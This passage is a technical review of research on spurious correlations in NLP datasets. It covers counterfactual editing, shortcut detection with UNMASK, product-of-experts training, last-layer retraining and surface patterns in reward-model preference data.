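In the second reading, the reviewer's opinion y causes the wording x₁, while z links that opinion to another influence on the text, which produces x₂. Even without measurement noise, x₂ gets some weight because wording is imperfect evidence of opinion. With all coefficients and variances again set to 1, the weights are 0.625 and 0.125. Editing now means intervening on the label, and the editor simulates the review that would have been written if the opinion had been the opposite. This also breaks the link with x₂. But a minimal edit is probably a poor simulation, since a reviewer who had loved the film might have discussed different scenes. The first reading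 fits the instructions better.

To test the account, the researchers replaced either the edited words or the unedited words in the training reviews with random ones. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when they replaced all the edited words or all the unedited words.

| Classifier | Words replaced | IMDb | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | Edited | −11 | −28.7 |
| SVM | Unedited | −10 | +1.5 |
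| BERT | Edited | −18.4 | −31.4 |
| BERT | Unedited | −16.1 | −13.6 |

Any sentiment classifier would do worse without the words that express an opinion, but the drop was much larger on Yelp than on IMDb, where the remaining words could still help. Replacing unedited words did not cause this larger drop on Yelp, though only the SVM improved there. The pattern did not appear when the researchers chose the words with automatic methods, which estimate how much each word influences a classifier. They call their analysis speculative and warn that links such as the one between genre and sentiment sometimes carry over, for instance from book reviews to audiobook reviews.

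### When editing does not help

Edited data often did not help with NLI, although on this account it should help wherever spurious links change. In *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) trained RoBERTa on the 8,300 original and edited pairs and tested it on MNLI. The model did no better than one trained on 8,300 ordinary SNLI pairs. Both did better than one trained on the 1,700 originals alone, so the edits had some value as extra data.

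One likely reason is that minimal edits repeat most of the original wording. The combined data contained 42,500 different four-word sequences, compared with 60,200 in the ordinary sample. If an edit takes as long as writing a new pair, it adds less variety for the same work. Huang and colleagues still consider edited examples valuable for testing models.

The model trained on edited data did worse than the other two models on a test that appends "and false is not true" to every hypothesis, which leaves the correct label unchanged.

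Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, attribute these failures to the changes that editors don't make. In their example, the premise describes a lady next to her two children, who are eating a pizza, and the hypothesis is "The two children near the lady are eating something". An editor turns this into a contradiction by replacing "eating" with "drinking". "Two" now occurs once with each label, as "horror" does in the edited reviews, so a simple word-based classifier learns to ignore it as spurious, even though it is also a causal feature. The classifier will then miss the contradiction in "The three children near the lady are eating something".

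They also study this in a linear model where the causal features and the spurious ones are equally informative. Let m be the share of the causal signal that editors change, measured by squared length. Joshi and He prove that editing can do more harm than good when m is small, and give 0.767 as the threshold. Their stated assumptions actually seem to give a lower one. The error, relative to a model that uses the causal features correctly, works out as

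(1 − m) / (2(1 + m)) with incomplete edits, and 1/6 with no edits

These are equal when m is 0.5. Either way, if editors change only a small share of the causal features, a model can perform worse than it would have without the edits.

Real edits gave the same result. Joshi and He sorted the edited SNLI pairs by type of change and trained RoBERTa on 1,400 examples at a time. The table shows percentage accuracy on three types of edited test pair.

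| Training data | Words replaced | Words inserted | Negation changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SNLI pairs | 75.2 | 74.9 | 69.3 |
| Pairs with words replaced | 79.7 | 68.6 | 66.0 |
| Pairs with words inserted | 67.8 | 79.3 | 55.0 |

Training on one kind of edit raised accuracy on test pairs edited in the same way and lowered it on the other kinds shown. Accuracy on MNLI rose when Joshi and He mixed more kinds of edit without increasing the total number of examples. Edited data gave higher accuracy on MNLI than ordinary data only with fewer than about 2,000 examples, perhaps because further edits repeated the same few kinds of change. BERT scored slightly higher on MNLI with edited data (60.2%) than without it (59.7%), but RoBERTa, which had learned from more text beforehand, scored lower with edited data (70.0%) than without it (73.8%).

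Like the crowdworkers who wrote SNLI, editors have habits that affect the data. Editing weakened the hypothesis's overall link with the label but strengthened two of the best-known shortcuts. Hypotheses containing negation were contradictions even more often in the edited data than in the originals, and the link between word overlap and entailment also became stronger. On MNLI pairs that contain negation but are not contradictions, accuracy fell from 63.3% to 55.7%.

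### How often an edit should change the label

Gardner and colleagues look at editing in terms of their requirement that no single word should predict the label. They define edit sensitivity, s, as the probability that the label changes during editing, given that a certain word is in the edited text. Suppose a share p of the original texts with the word are positive and the editor changes only other words. If s is the same for positive and negative texts, the share of the edited texts that are positive is

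p(1 − s) + (1 − p)s

When s is one half, this equals one half whatever p was. The table starts from a word with p = 0.9.

| Edits that change the label | Share positive, edited texts only | Share positive, originals and edits together |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Half | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| All | 0.10 | 0.50 |

Edits should change the label about half the time when a dataset contains only edited texts. If every edit changes the label, the edited texts have a bias as strong as the originals' but in the opposite direction. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton's dataset also includes the originals, so the two biases cancel.

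Gardner and colleagues measured sensitivity in expert-edited versions of two datasets. The median sensitivity across words was 0.429 for BoolQ, a dataset of yes/no questions about paragraphs, and 1.00 for IMDb. Many words in the original BoolQ questions favoured "yes", but after editing almost none had a detectable correlation with the answer. The edited IMDb reviews had about as many detectable correlations between words and labels as the originals, and both results fit the formula.

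The proof assumes that the words in a text, the chance of editing each one and the chance of changing the label are all independent. Gardner and colleagues concede that human edits can't satisfy this, and offer the result as a guideline for monitoring a dataset as it grows. Edits that leave the label alone are also worth including because they show directly that a change did not affect the label, whereas an editor who always reverses the label only implies this about the words left untouched.

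### Editing when a common cause links the features

Reddy, Bachu and colleagues (2023), in *On Counterfactual Data Augmentation Under Confounding*, ask which features an editor has to change when a common cause makes causal and non-causal features correlated. They measure the confounding between two features as twice their mutual information, which is zero when neither feature helps predict the other. In their causal graph, setting the causal feature independently of the common cause reduces this measure to zero in the new examples. Setting all the confounded non-causal features also works, but someone has to identify them first. Altering the input as a whole does not work, because the features stay correlated within it. For example, if someone built new reviews from pieces of old ones, "Spielberg" would often appear in the same piece as the praise.

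This supports editing only the words that express the verdict. But the proof covers only the newly generated examples, so adding them to the originals can leave some of the correlation in place, as in the middle row of the table above.

The experiments used only images. In one, a digit's colour had a 0.95 correlation with its label in the training data and none in the test data. A model trained in the ordinary way scored 69.8%. Adding images in which only the digit's shape had been changed raised the score to 80.3% when a diffusion model generated them, but lowered it to 61.3% when an older type of generator did. So choosing the right feature to change is not enough if the edits are poor.

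### Edits written by language models

Early programs for reversing the sentiment of a text were poor substitutes for human editors. Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues tried four of them. BERT scored between 61.8% and 78.4% on Amazon reviews after training on the programs' edits, compared with 83.3% after training on human edits and 80.0% when additional unedited reviews were used instead.

Newer language models are much better editors. The pipeline in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* starts with SNLI pairs whose hypotheses contain phrases that predict the label, such as "nobody is". GPT-5 mini edits the premise to change the label without changing the hypothesis. GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash must then both approve the result. Every hypothesis with "nobody is" was a contradiction in the original data, compared with half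 in the new validation set.

The study measured consistency, the share of pairs for which a classifier labels both the original and the edited version correctly. Training on the edited data together with a fresh sample of SNLI in each round raised consistency from 63.5% to 81.0%. Accuracy on ordinary SNLI fell only from 89.4% to 88.4%, but it fell to 84.1% without the fresh samples.

Some of the consistency gain may come from learning the judges' conventions. The judges were instructed to treat the premise as a complete description of the scene, so anything it doesn't mention does not exist. Under this rule, "A man plays a guitar" contradicts "A dog is asleep", though most readers would call the pair neutral. The paper argues that SNLI, which uses photo captions, already works roughly this way, but the rule would be wrong for most other texts. The same pipeline produced the validation edits,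 although the author also checked those by hand.

Language models can also write freer edits than the crowdworkers did. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (2022) reports that adding freer edits to the training data helped sentiment classification more than adding minimal ones, as long as the edited texts stayed fairly similar to the originals. This fits Joshi and He's finding that variety matters, but a freer edit is weaker evidence about any particular feature because it changes more of the text.

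### Cancelling unintended changes

A language model told to change one feature of a text often changes others. Srivastava and colleagues use such rewrites to train reward models, but they regard ideal counterfactual texts as unattainable and treat the rewrites as approximations. A model may also miss part of the intended change. In one example from Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), *RATE*, GPT-4o changed "the worst movie" to "the best movie" but kept the reviewer's statement that they had given it "a 2 instead of a 1".

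Reber and colleagues want to measure how much an attribute affects a reward model's score, but rewriting a text to change that attribute can also introduce unrequested changes, such as corrected typos. They therefore rewrite each text twice, first reversing the attribute and then restoring it, and compare the two rewrites with each other. Suppose positive sentiment adds 2 points to the score, correct spelling adds 1, and the rewriting model always corrects typos. For a positive text with typos, the original and the first rewrite differ by only 1 point, while the two rewrites differ by 2, which is the actual effect of sentiment.

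| Version | Sentiment | Typos | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Positive | Yes | 5 |
| First rewrite | Negative | No | 4 |
| Second rewrite | Positive | No | 6 |

Comparing the original with the first rewrite gives an effect of 1, which is too small because the corrected spelling offsets part of the loss. Comparing the two rewrites gives the correct effect, 2. For a negative original with typos, a single rewrite would give 3. These errors would cancel in a dataset with equal numbers of positive and negative originals, but if 80% were positive, the average would be 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4.

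Reber and colleagues prove that rewriting twice gives an unbiased estimate under two assumptions. First, the unintended changes must not depend on the direction of the rewrite. A model that writes longer texts whenever it makes them negative would violate this assumption. Second, the unintended changes must affect the score separately from the attribute. This is plausible for some reward scores but harder to meet for yes/no labels, because a small change may reverse the label of a borderline text but have no effect on a clear case. To use the method on a dataset's labels, researchers would also need people to label both rewrites.

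Rewriting twice can't determine what the attribute is. Reber and colleagues point out that asking for a "more helpful" answer and asking for one with additional relevant information are different interventions. *Compared to What?* (2026), which studies edits to language models' prompts, notes that every attribute has to appear in some wording, so an edit to the attribute always changes the wording too. It proposes checking whether the edit has a larger effect than harmless rewording.

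The same check would be useful for labels. SNLI's annotators often disagreed, so some labels would change if new annotators read the same text. If 12% of labels changed after an edit and 10% changed after a neutral paraphrase, the edited feature could explain only a small part of the 12%.

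## Testing whether a trained model relies on a feature, and removing the reliance

Experimenters can also use edits to test what a trained classifier relies on, by recording how its predictions change instead of asking readers for new labels. A correlation in the training data does not show that the classifier uses it. A RoBERTa model that Srikanth and Rudinger trained on SNLI's hypotheses alone scored 70%, and one they trained on both premises and hypotheses scored 91%, but the second model might still have relied on cues in the hypotheses.

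### Changing the premise

Srikanth and Rudinger tested whether models use the premise by rewriting the premises and keeping the hypotheses. One original premise described a girl walking an ox in a green field, which contradicts the hypothesis "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert". The rewritten premise put her on the ox's back in the Sahara, which makes the hypothesis true. They chose pairs that a hypothesis-only or word-based classifier had labelled correctly, so a model that ignored the premise would usually keep its old answer and be wrong. The RoBERTa model trained on both premises and hypotheses labelled about 73% of the 300 edited SNLI pairs correctly.

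Accuracy was between 76% and 90% for five of the six possible changes of label, but only 42% when the edit turned a neutral pair into an entailment. Each figure is based on 50 pairs. The model scored 78% when the edit turned neutral pairs into contradictions, so it wasn't simply predicting "neutral" for these hypotheses regardless of the edit. It may have needed stronger evidence to predict entailment when a hypothesis contained the kind of detail that crowdworkers add to neutral hypotheses.

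Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, automated the idea by replacing each premise with the premise of another pair chosen at random. Unrelated sentences are normally neutral, so a model that had answered "entailment" or "contradiction" should change its answer. Models trained on MNLI changed their answers in 47% to 82% of cases, and models trained on RTE, the small entailment dataset, in 97% to 100%.

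A high score from partial inputs is a reason to test whether a model trained on full inputs relies on that part alone, but it does not show that the model does. Hypotheses alone predict the label much better in MNLI than in RTE, which seems to suggest that models use whatever cues the data offer. In three reading-comprehension datasets, however, partial inputs predicted the answer even better relative to the baseline, and models trained on the full input still changed their answers more than 95% of the time.

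A model can pass this test and still rely on other shortcuts. Random pairs of sentences share few words, so a model that relies on word overlap would correctly label them neutral. The test also failed on SNLI, where only 70% of 50 random pairs were neutral, because many captions could describe the same man or dog.

With current language models, a high partial-input score may not indicate a shortcut. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, gave 12 models the answer choices from multiple-choice tests without the questions. GPT-5 got 55.7% right on ARC, a school science test on which guessing usually gives about 25%. Some of the models' written reasoning used shallow cues, such as choosing 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. But the models often tried to work out the missing question. When they tried this and answered correctly,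 their guess matched the real question 83% of the time, compared with 9% when they answered wrongly. Balepur and colleagues could not rule out that the models had seen the tests before, and written reasoning may not reflect how a model reached its answer.

### From a pattern in the data to a test of the model

Replacing the whole premise shows whether a model uses it, but not which cues in the hypothesis the model relies on. *UNMASK* tests individual patterns with a largely automatic procedure:

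1. GPT-4o reads 5,000 MNLI training pairs in small batches, without the labels, and proposes patterns that might act as shortcuts. It writes each one as a line of code that returns true or false for any pair.
2. Another language model, Qwen3-32B, checks the code. Removing faulty patterns and near-duplicates reduces 625 proposals to 172.
3. A statistical test looks for patterns that go with a label in 70% of the pairs, then checks the result in the other 30%. After more merging, the ten with the highest scores remain.
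4. The researchers look at pairs where a pattern points to the wrong label, and check whether the classifier chooses that label unusually often. All ten patterns passed this check for both BERT and RoBERTa.
5. GPT-4o edits pairs to remove the pattern and keep the label. The code confirms that the pattern has gone, and Qwen3-32B labels the new pair without seeing the old label.
6. The researchers measure the change in the classifier's probability for the label that goes with the pattern:

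shift = P(label | edited pair) − P(label | original pair)

A model counts as using a pattern if the average shift is a fall of more than 3 percentage points and is significant at the 1% level. BERT used nine of the ten patterns and RoBERTa used six. The table shows five of the ten, and its shifts appear to be BERT's, since RoBERTa's were below 3 points for the patterns that only BERT used.

| Pattern | Label | Odds ratio | Edited pairs | Shift (points) | Used by |
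|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | Entailment | 3.5 | 106 | −15.0 | Both |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as premise | Neutral | 3.3 | 93 | −11.1 | Both |
| Negation in hypothesis | Contradiction | 2.9 | 421 | −7.9 | Both |
| "There", "was", "is" or "are" in premise, "no" or "none" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 5.4 | 78 | −6.8 | BERT |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in premise, "never", "none" or "no" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 10.0 | 27 | −7.4 | Neither |

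The odds ratio is the odds of the label when the pattern is present, divided by the odds when it is absent. In the last row, 83% of pairs with the pattern were contradictions, which gives odds of 0.83/0.17 = 4.9. About a third of the other pairs were contradictions, which gives odds of about 0.49, so the odds ratio is 4.9/0.49 = 10.

*UNMASK* presents this row as evidence that a strong correlation in the data need not affect a model. The reading-comprehension results show that the general point is right, but this row is a poor example because it leaves open whether BERT uses the pattern. The average shift was almost as large as the one for negation. It missed significance because there were only 27 edited pairs, and by the paper's own calculation such a test has a 34% chance of detecting an effect of this size. With the same average and spread, 421 pairs would have given a t-statistic of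 about −6.5 instead of −1.6. The correlation itself is also uncertain, because the reported percentages mean that only about six pairs in the 30% sample had the pattern, five of them contradictions.

### What the edits change

Errors in the edits could also explain part of the confirmed results. A human reviewer checked 50 of the accepted NLI edits and found that five had changed the correct label, for instance by softening "never" to "rarely". If a tenth of all the edits did this, and BERT's confidence in the old label fell by 80 points on those pairs as a result, the average would fall by 8 points even if BERT used no shortcut. The actual effect is probably smaller, since all five cases were borderline. RoBERTa's predictions also hardly changed after the edits for the three patterns that only BERT used, which suggests that label errors did not cause BERT's shifts there.

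When a pair contains several patterns, GPT-4o removes them together, so *UNMASK* treats each shift as an upper limit on the pattern's own effect. This is reasonable if the patterns all favour the same label, but if one favours entailment and another contradiction, their effects could partly cancel.

An edit can also remove a pattern without removing its meaning. In one edit, the hypothesis "neither Hindu nor Buddhist temples may take the pagoda form" became a statement that they "cannot use" it. The code for negation lists "can't" but not "cannot", so it counted the negation as gone. This edit can test whether a classifier depends on particular words, because the hypothesis still denies the premise and the label should stay the same, but it does not test whether the classifier handles negation correctly.

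### The zero result for sentiment words

The same limitation explains why BERT, by the paper's criterion, used none of the patterns tested on two film-review datasets, IMDb and SST-2. The procedure found strong patterns in these datasets, such as the presence of "bad", "worst" or "terrible" in negative reviews, and there were enough examples to test eight patterns on IMDb and five on SST-2. The average shifts were below 1 point.

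The results in *UNMASK* do not show that BERT ignores the word "terrible". The edits had to keep the review negative, so an editor could replace "a terrible film" with "a dreadful film" but not with "a wonderful film". A classifier that treats both "terrible" and "dreadful" as negative should give the same answer before and after the first edit. The second edit would test whether the meaning of "terrible" affects the prediction, but *UNMASK* excludes it by design. IMDb reviews are also long, so a review without "terrible" usually contains plenty of other criticism.

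The paper's main explanation, that sentiment words correlate with the label "because they are what the task measures", is sensible. Its appendix makes the stronger claim that the models "have learned to ignore" these correlations, which does not follow. The result shows that BERT did not need these exact words when the rest of the review expressed the same opinion, but it doesn't separate words that help determine the label from words that don't.

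Toxicity gave the opposite result, even though insults are as relevant to toxicity as "terrible" is to sentiment. *UNMASK* applied the procedure to CivilComments, a dataset of online comments labelled toxic or non-toxic, and both classifiers used all ten patterns. Insults such as "idiot" and "stupid" had the largest effect, and removing them lowered BERT's probability of toxicity by 67 points. If the edited comments were still toxic, as the procedure requires, the classifier had a real weakness, because it failed to detect hostility expressed in other words.

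Six other patterns contained words for religions, ethnic groups or sexual orientations, with shifts of 43 to 52 points. These are more worrying because, as with dialect, a comment can contain these words without being toxic. GPT-4o often removed insults and identity terms in the same edit, so the size of these shifts is uncertain. In a stricter test that removed one pattern at a time, nine of the ten patterns still had a significant effect on BERT.

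### Training with a product of experts

Once researchers know which shortcut a model uses, they can try to make it unnecessary during training. Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, first train a small "bias-only" model that sees only the shortcut. They then train the main model as part of a product of experts, which multiplies the two models' probabilities for each label and rescales them to add up to 1:

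P(label) ∝ P_main(label) × P_bias(label)

At test time they use the main model alone. Suppose that, for an example containing "not", the bias-only model gives contradiction a probability of 0.8 and the other two labels 0.1 each, while the main model still gives every label one third. The loss, minus the logarithm of the correct label's probability, is then as follows:

| Correct label | Loss, main model alone | Loss, product |
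|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | 1.10 | 0.22 |
| Entailment | 1.10 | 2.30 |

The loss is already low when the shortcut gives the right answer, so the main model gains little by learning the shortcut. It has to use other evidence when the shortcut is wrong. If the correct label is entailment, for example, the main model would need to give it a probability of 0.82, and split the rest equally, just to bring the product to 0.5.

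Multiplying the probabilities from the bias-only model and the main model is justified if the shortcut and the rest of the text are independent given the label. Negation breaks this assumption. If the premise is "The dogs are running", a hypothesis of the form "The dogs are ... running" almost has to contain "not" to contradict it, whereas "The dogs are asleep" contradicts it without negation. To demonstrate the problem, Clark and colleagues added two tokens to MNLI, one that usually indicated the label and another that showed when the first was random. In the random cases, the main model gave the indicated label an average probability of 22.5%, when it should have been about 33%. It had learned to correct for the bias-only model's mistakes and still did so after that model was removed.

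Their remedy adjusts the shortcut's influence by raising P_bias to a power that the main model learns to set for each text. A power of 0 removes the shortcut's influence, and a power of 1 gives the simple product. This solved the problem with the artificial tokens, but did less well than the simple product on HANS, the test of word-overlap shortcuts. BERT scored 62.4% on HANS with standard training, 64.0% with the learned power and 67.9% with the simple product. An even simpler method, which weights each training example by 1 minus the bias-only model's probability for the correct label, scored 69.2%. The scores varied a lot between training runs, so the order of these methods is uncertain.

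Knowing exactly what the shortcut is seems to help more than the choice of formula does. *Overcoming Spurious Correlations in NLP* (He, 2022) compares bias-only models in a similar method. BERT's F1 score on non-entailed HANS pairs was 36.4 with standard training, 48.1 when the bias-only model used the hypothesis, and 57.7 when it used hand-picked features such as word overlap. Accuracy on MNLI fell from 84.5% to 81.7% with the hand-picked features.

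*UNMASK* uses its confirmed patterns as the input to the bias-only model. Its best version also gives more weight to rare combinations of pattern and label. This version raised BERT's HANS accuracy from 52.4% to 65.0% and lowered its MNLI accuracy by about 1 point or less. RoBERTa's HANS accuracy rose 4 points from 74.5%. Most of BERT's gain was on pairs that rearrange the premise's words, where accuracy on non-entailed examples rose from 10% to 55%. On the two other kinds of non-entailed pair, its accuracy reached only 19% and 35%, still worse than guessing.

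### A 2026 study on SNLI

*Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (Mathew, 2026) reports a much smaller trade-off on SNLI. Accuracy fell from 89.3% to 89.1%, while agreement with a hypothesis-only model fell from 49.85% to 45.0%. Some agreement is expected because both models are often right. A perfect classifier would agree with the hypothesis-only model exactly as often as that model is correct, so the right baseline is the hypothesis-only model's accuracy. The paper's results table gives this as 45.8%, which would mean that the excess agreement disappeared. But the text gives it as 57.7%, which would make the reported 45.0% agreement impossible, because two classifiers with accuracies of 89.1% and 57.7% must both be right on at least 46.8% of examples.

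Despite its title, the method does not multiply probabilities. It weights each example by

weight = 1 / (confidence^1.5 + ε)

where confidence is the hypothesis-only model's highest probability for any label and ε is a small constant. This gives little weight to examples where the shortcut is confidently wrong, although these are the ones that teach a model not to trust it. The weighting that Clark and colleagues tested would emphasise them. If the hypothesis-only model gives contradiction 0.90 and entailment 0.05, their weight is 0.10 when the label is contradiction and 0.95 when it is entailment. Mathew's weight is the same in both cases.

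The study therefore provides little evidence about product of experts itself, and none about HANS, which it did not use. On 150 SNLI pairs that contain negation and share many words, accuracy rose from 78.9% to 82.7%, a difference of about six pairs. The paper labels its comparison of different exponents "simulated", so there is no experimental support for choosing 1.5.

### Retraining the last layer

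Product of experts changes how the whole model learns. Another approach needs less computation and is based on the assumption that the model has already learned what it needs but weights it badly. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, found evidence for this with a model trained on pictures of land birds and water birds, 95% of them against a matching background. Its lowest accuracy on any combination of bird and background, such as water birds on land, was 73.8%. With the backgrounds replaced by plain grey, the same model scored 93.7% on the worse of the two classes, close to the 94.7% of a model trained on balanced pictures. The model had learned to recognise the birds but was giving the background too much weight.

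Their remedy retrains only the model's last layer, which turns its internal features into a prediction, on a small held-out set with equal numbers of examples from each group. Background doesn't predict the type of bird in this set, so relying on it would do little to improve the new layer's predictions. This differs from null-space projection, which deletes the unwanted information, and from invariance penalties, which penalize reliance on it throughout training.

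The method requires a group label for each example, which *UNMASK* gets from its patterns. It forms a group for every combination of label and presence or absence of a pattern, then takes equal numbers of examples from each. On CivilComments, this raised BERT's worst-group accuracy from 58.97% to 71.84% and lowered its average accuracy from 92.6% to 91.0%. Worst-group accuracy here is measured over 16 groups, the toxic and non-toxic comments that mention each of eight identities. An earlier result with hand-labelled groups was a worst-group accuracy of 70.1%, so the automatic patterns worked about as well.

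The gain may not come entirely from weakening the link between identity and toxicity. Before retraining, BERT's worst group was toxic comments that mention Christians, so its main error there was failing to detect toxicity. Toxic comments are a minority of the dataset, and balancing the groups also balances the labels, which should make the classifier more likely to label any comment toxic. When the researchers defined groups by ten common insults and no identity terms, worst-group accuracy still averaged 64.8%, though it varied widely between runs. Filtering candidate words with the same statistical checks used for the patterns raised it to 68.2%, which leaves about 4 of the 13 points of gain attributable to the more elaborate patterns.

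Balance also seems to explain why retraining the last layer can help even when the held-out examples come from the same unbalanced data as the training set. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, found strong evidence that the improvement came mainly from better group balance in the held-out set, and that two newer methods that appear not to need group labels were balancing the groups implicitly. They had expected the improvement to come from how neural networks arrange their features late in training.

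### Why the best method depends on the task

The method that worked best on CivilComments did not help with NLI. The table gives BERT's results in per cent.

| Training | HANS accuracy | CivilComments worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 52.4 | 59.0 |
| Product of experts | 63.8 | 66.0 |
| Product of experts with group weights | 65.0 | 64.7 |
| Last layer retrained on balanced groups | No gain | 71.8 |
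| Whole model retrained on balanced groups | 56.8 | 67.0 |

RoBERTa showed the same reversal. *UNMASK* attributes it to differences between the types of shortcut. In CivilComments, identity terms push predictions towards one label, and changing a few weights in the last layer can correct this. NLI shortcuts involve relations between two sentences and affect all three labels. A model needs a representation of who paid whom to reject "The doctor paid the actor" as a consequence of "The doctor was paid by the actor", and a new last layer cannot create that representation.

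*Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations* (Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky, 2024) suggests that a network may also compute a useful feature in an early layer and discard it before the last. Retraining a classifier on selected features from all layers improved worst-group accuracy on several standard benchmarks. *UNMASK* did not try this on MNLI, so it is unclear whether BERT had lost the information or never learned it. He's slides give some support to the idea that BERT never learned it, since accuracy on HANS kept rising with further training after accuracy on MNLI had levelled off.

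The NLI results also show that a smaller reaction to edits does not by itself mean a model has improved. Retraining the last layer reduced BERT's average shift on the edited MNLI pairs by 62%, while product of experts reduced it by 52%. But accuracy on the worst group, neutral pairs with negation, fell from 62% to 38% with the retrained layer and rose to 71% with product of experts. Although that group has only 87 pairs, a difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

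### Surface patterns in preference data

The first half of *UNMASK*'s procedure needs only labelled texts, so the researchers also applied it to RewardBench2, a benchmark for reward models in which each prompt has preferred and rejected responses. The table shows how often responses with and without certain patterns had the stated outcome. The last column is calculated from the published odds ratios.

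| Subset | Pattern in response | Outcome | With pattern | Without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Apologetic language | Preferred | 89% | 24% |
| Mathematics | "Let me help you solve this step by step" | Preferred | 86% | 21% |
| Factuality | Markdown section headers | Preferred | 47% | 24% |
| Focus | More than 300 words | Rejected | 82% | 42% |
| Focus | More than three bullet points | Rejected | 81% | 41% |
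| Ties | Much longer than the prompt | Rejected | 84% | 72% |

This analysis did not involve a reward model, so these correlations in a benchmark are not evidence that any model relies on them. They still matter for the benchmark, because a reward model that simply gave higher scores to apologies would do well on the safety questions.

Some of the patterns probably reflect good reasons for a preference. The strongest one in the safety subset was refusing a request for personal information, and every such response in the held-out sample was the preferred one. Refusing is often the right answer to such a request, but saying "sorry" is not what makes it right. Penalizing a long answer can also be legitimate when it wanders off the subject, which is the kind of fault the Focus subset is about. An answer of the same length that stayed on the subject would not deserve the same penalty.

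Formatting is harder to defend. Factuality is supposed to reward true claims, and headers can make a long answer easier to read without making its claims true. Offering to solve a problem step by step does not make the solution correct either, though working through the steps may help. One pattern that *UNMASK* describes as annotation noise may not be noise. In the Ties subset, responses that named a house from *Harry Potter* were preferred more often, and naming a house was the correct answer if the prompt asked for one.

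To test whether a reward model relies on the apology in a refusal or the headers in a factual answer, researchers could remove that feature and see whether people still preferred the response and whether the model's score changed. If people's preference stayed the same but the score fell, the model would be relying on the apology or the headers.
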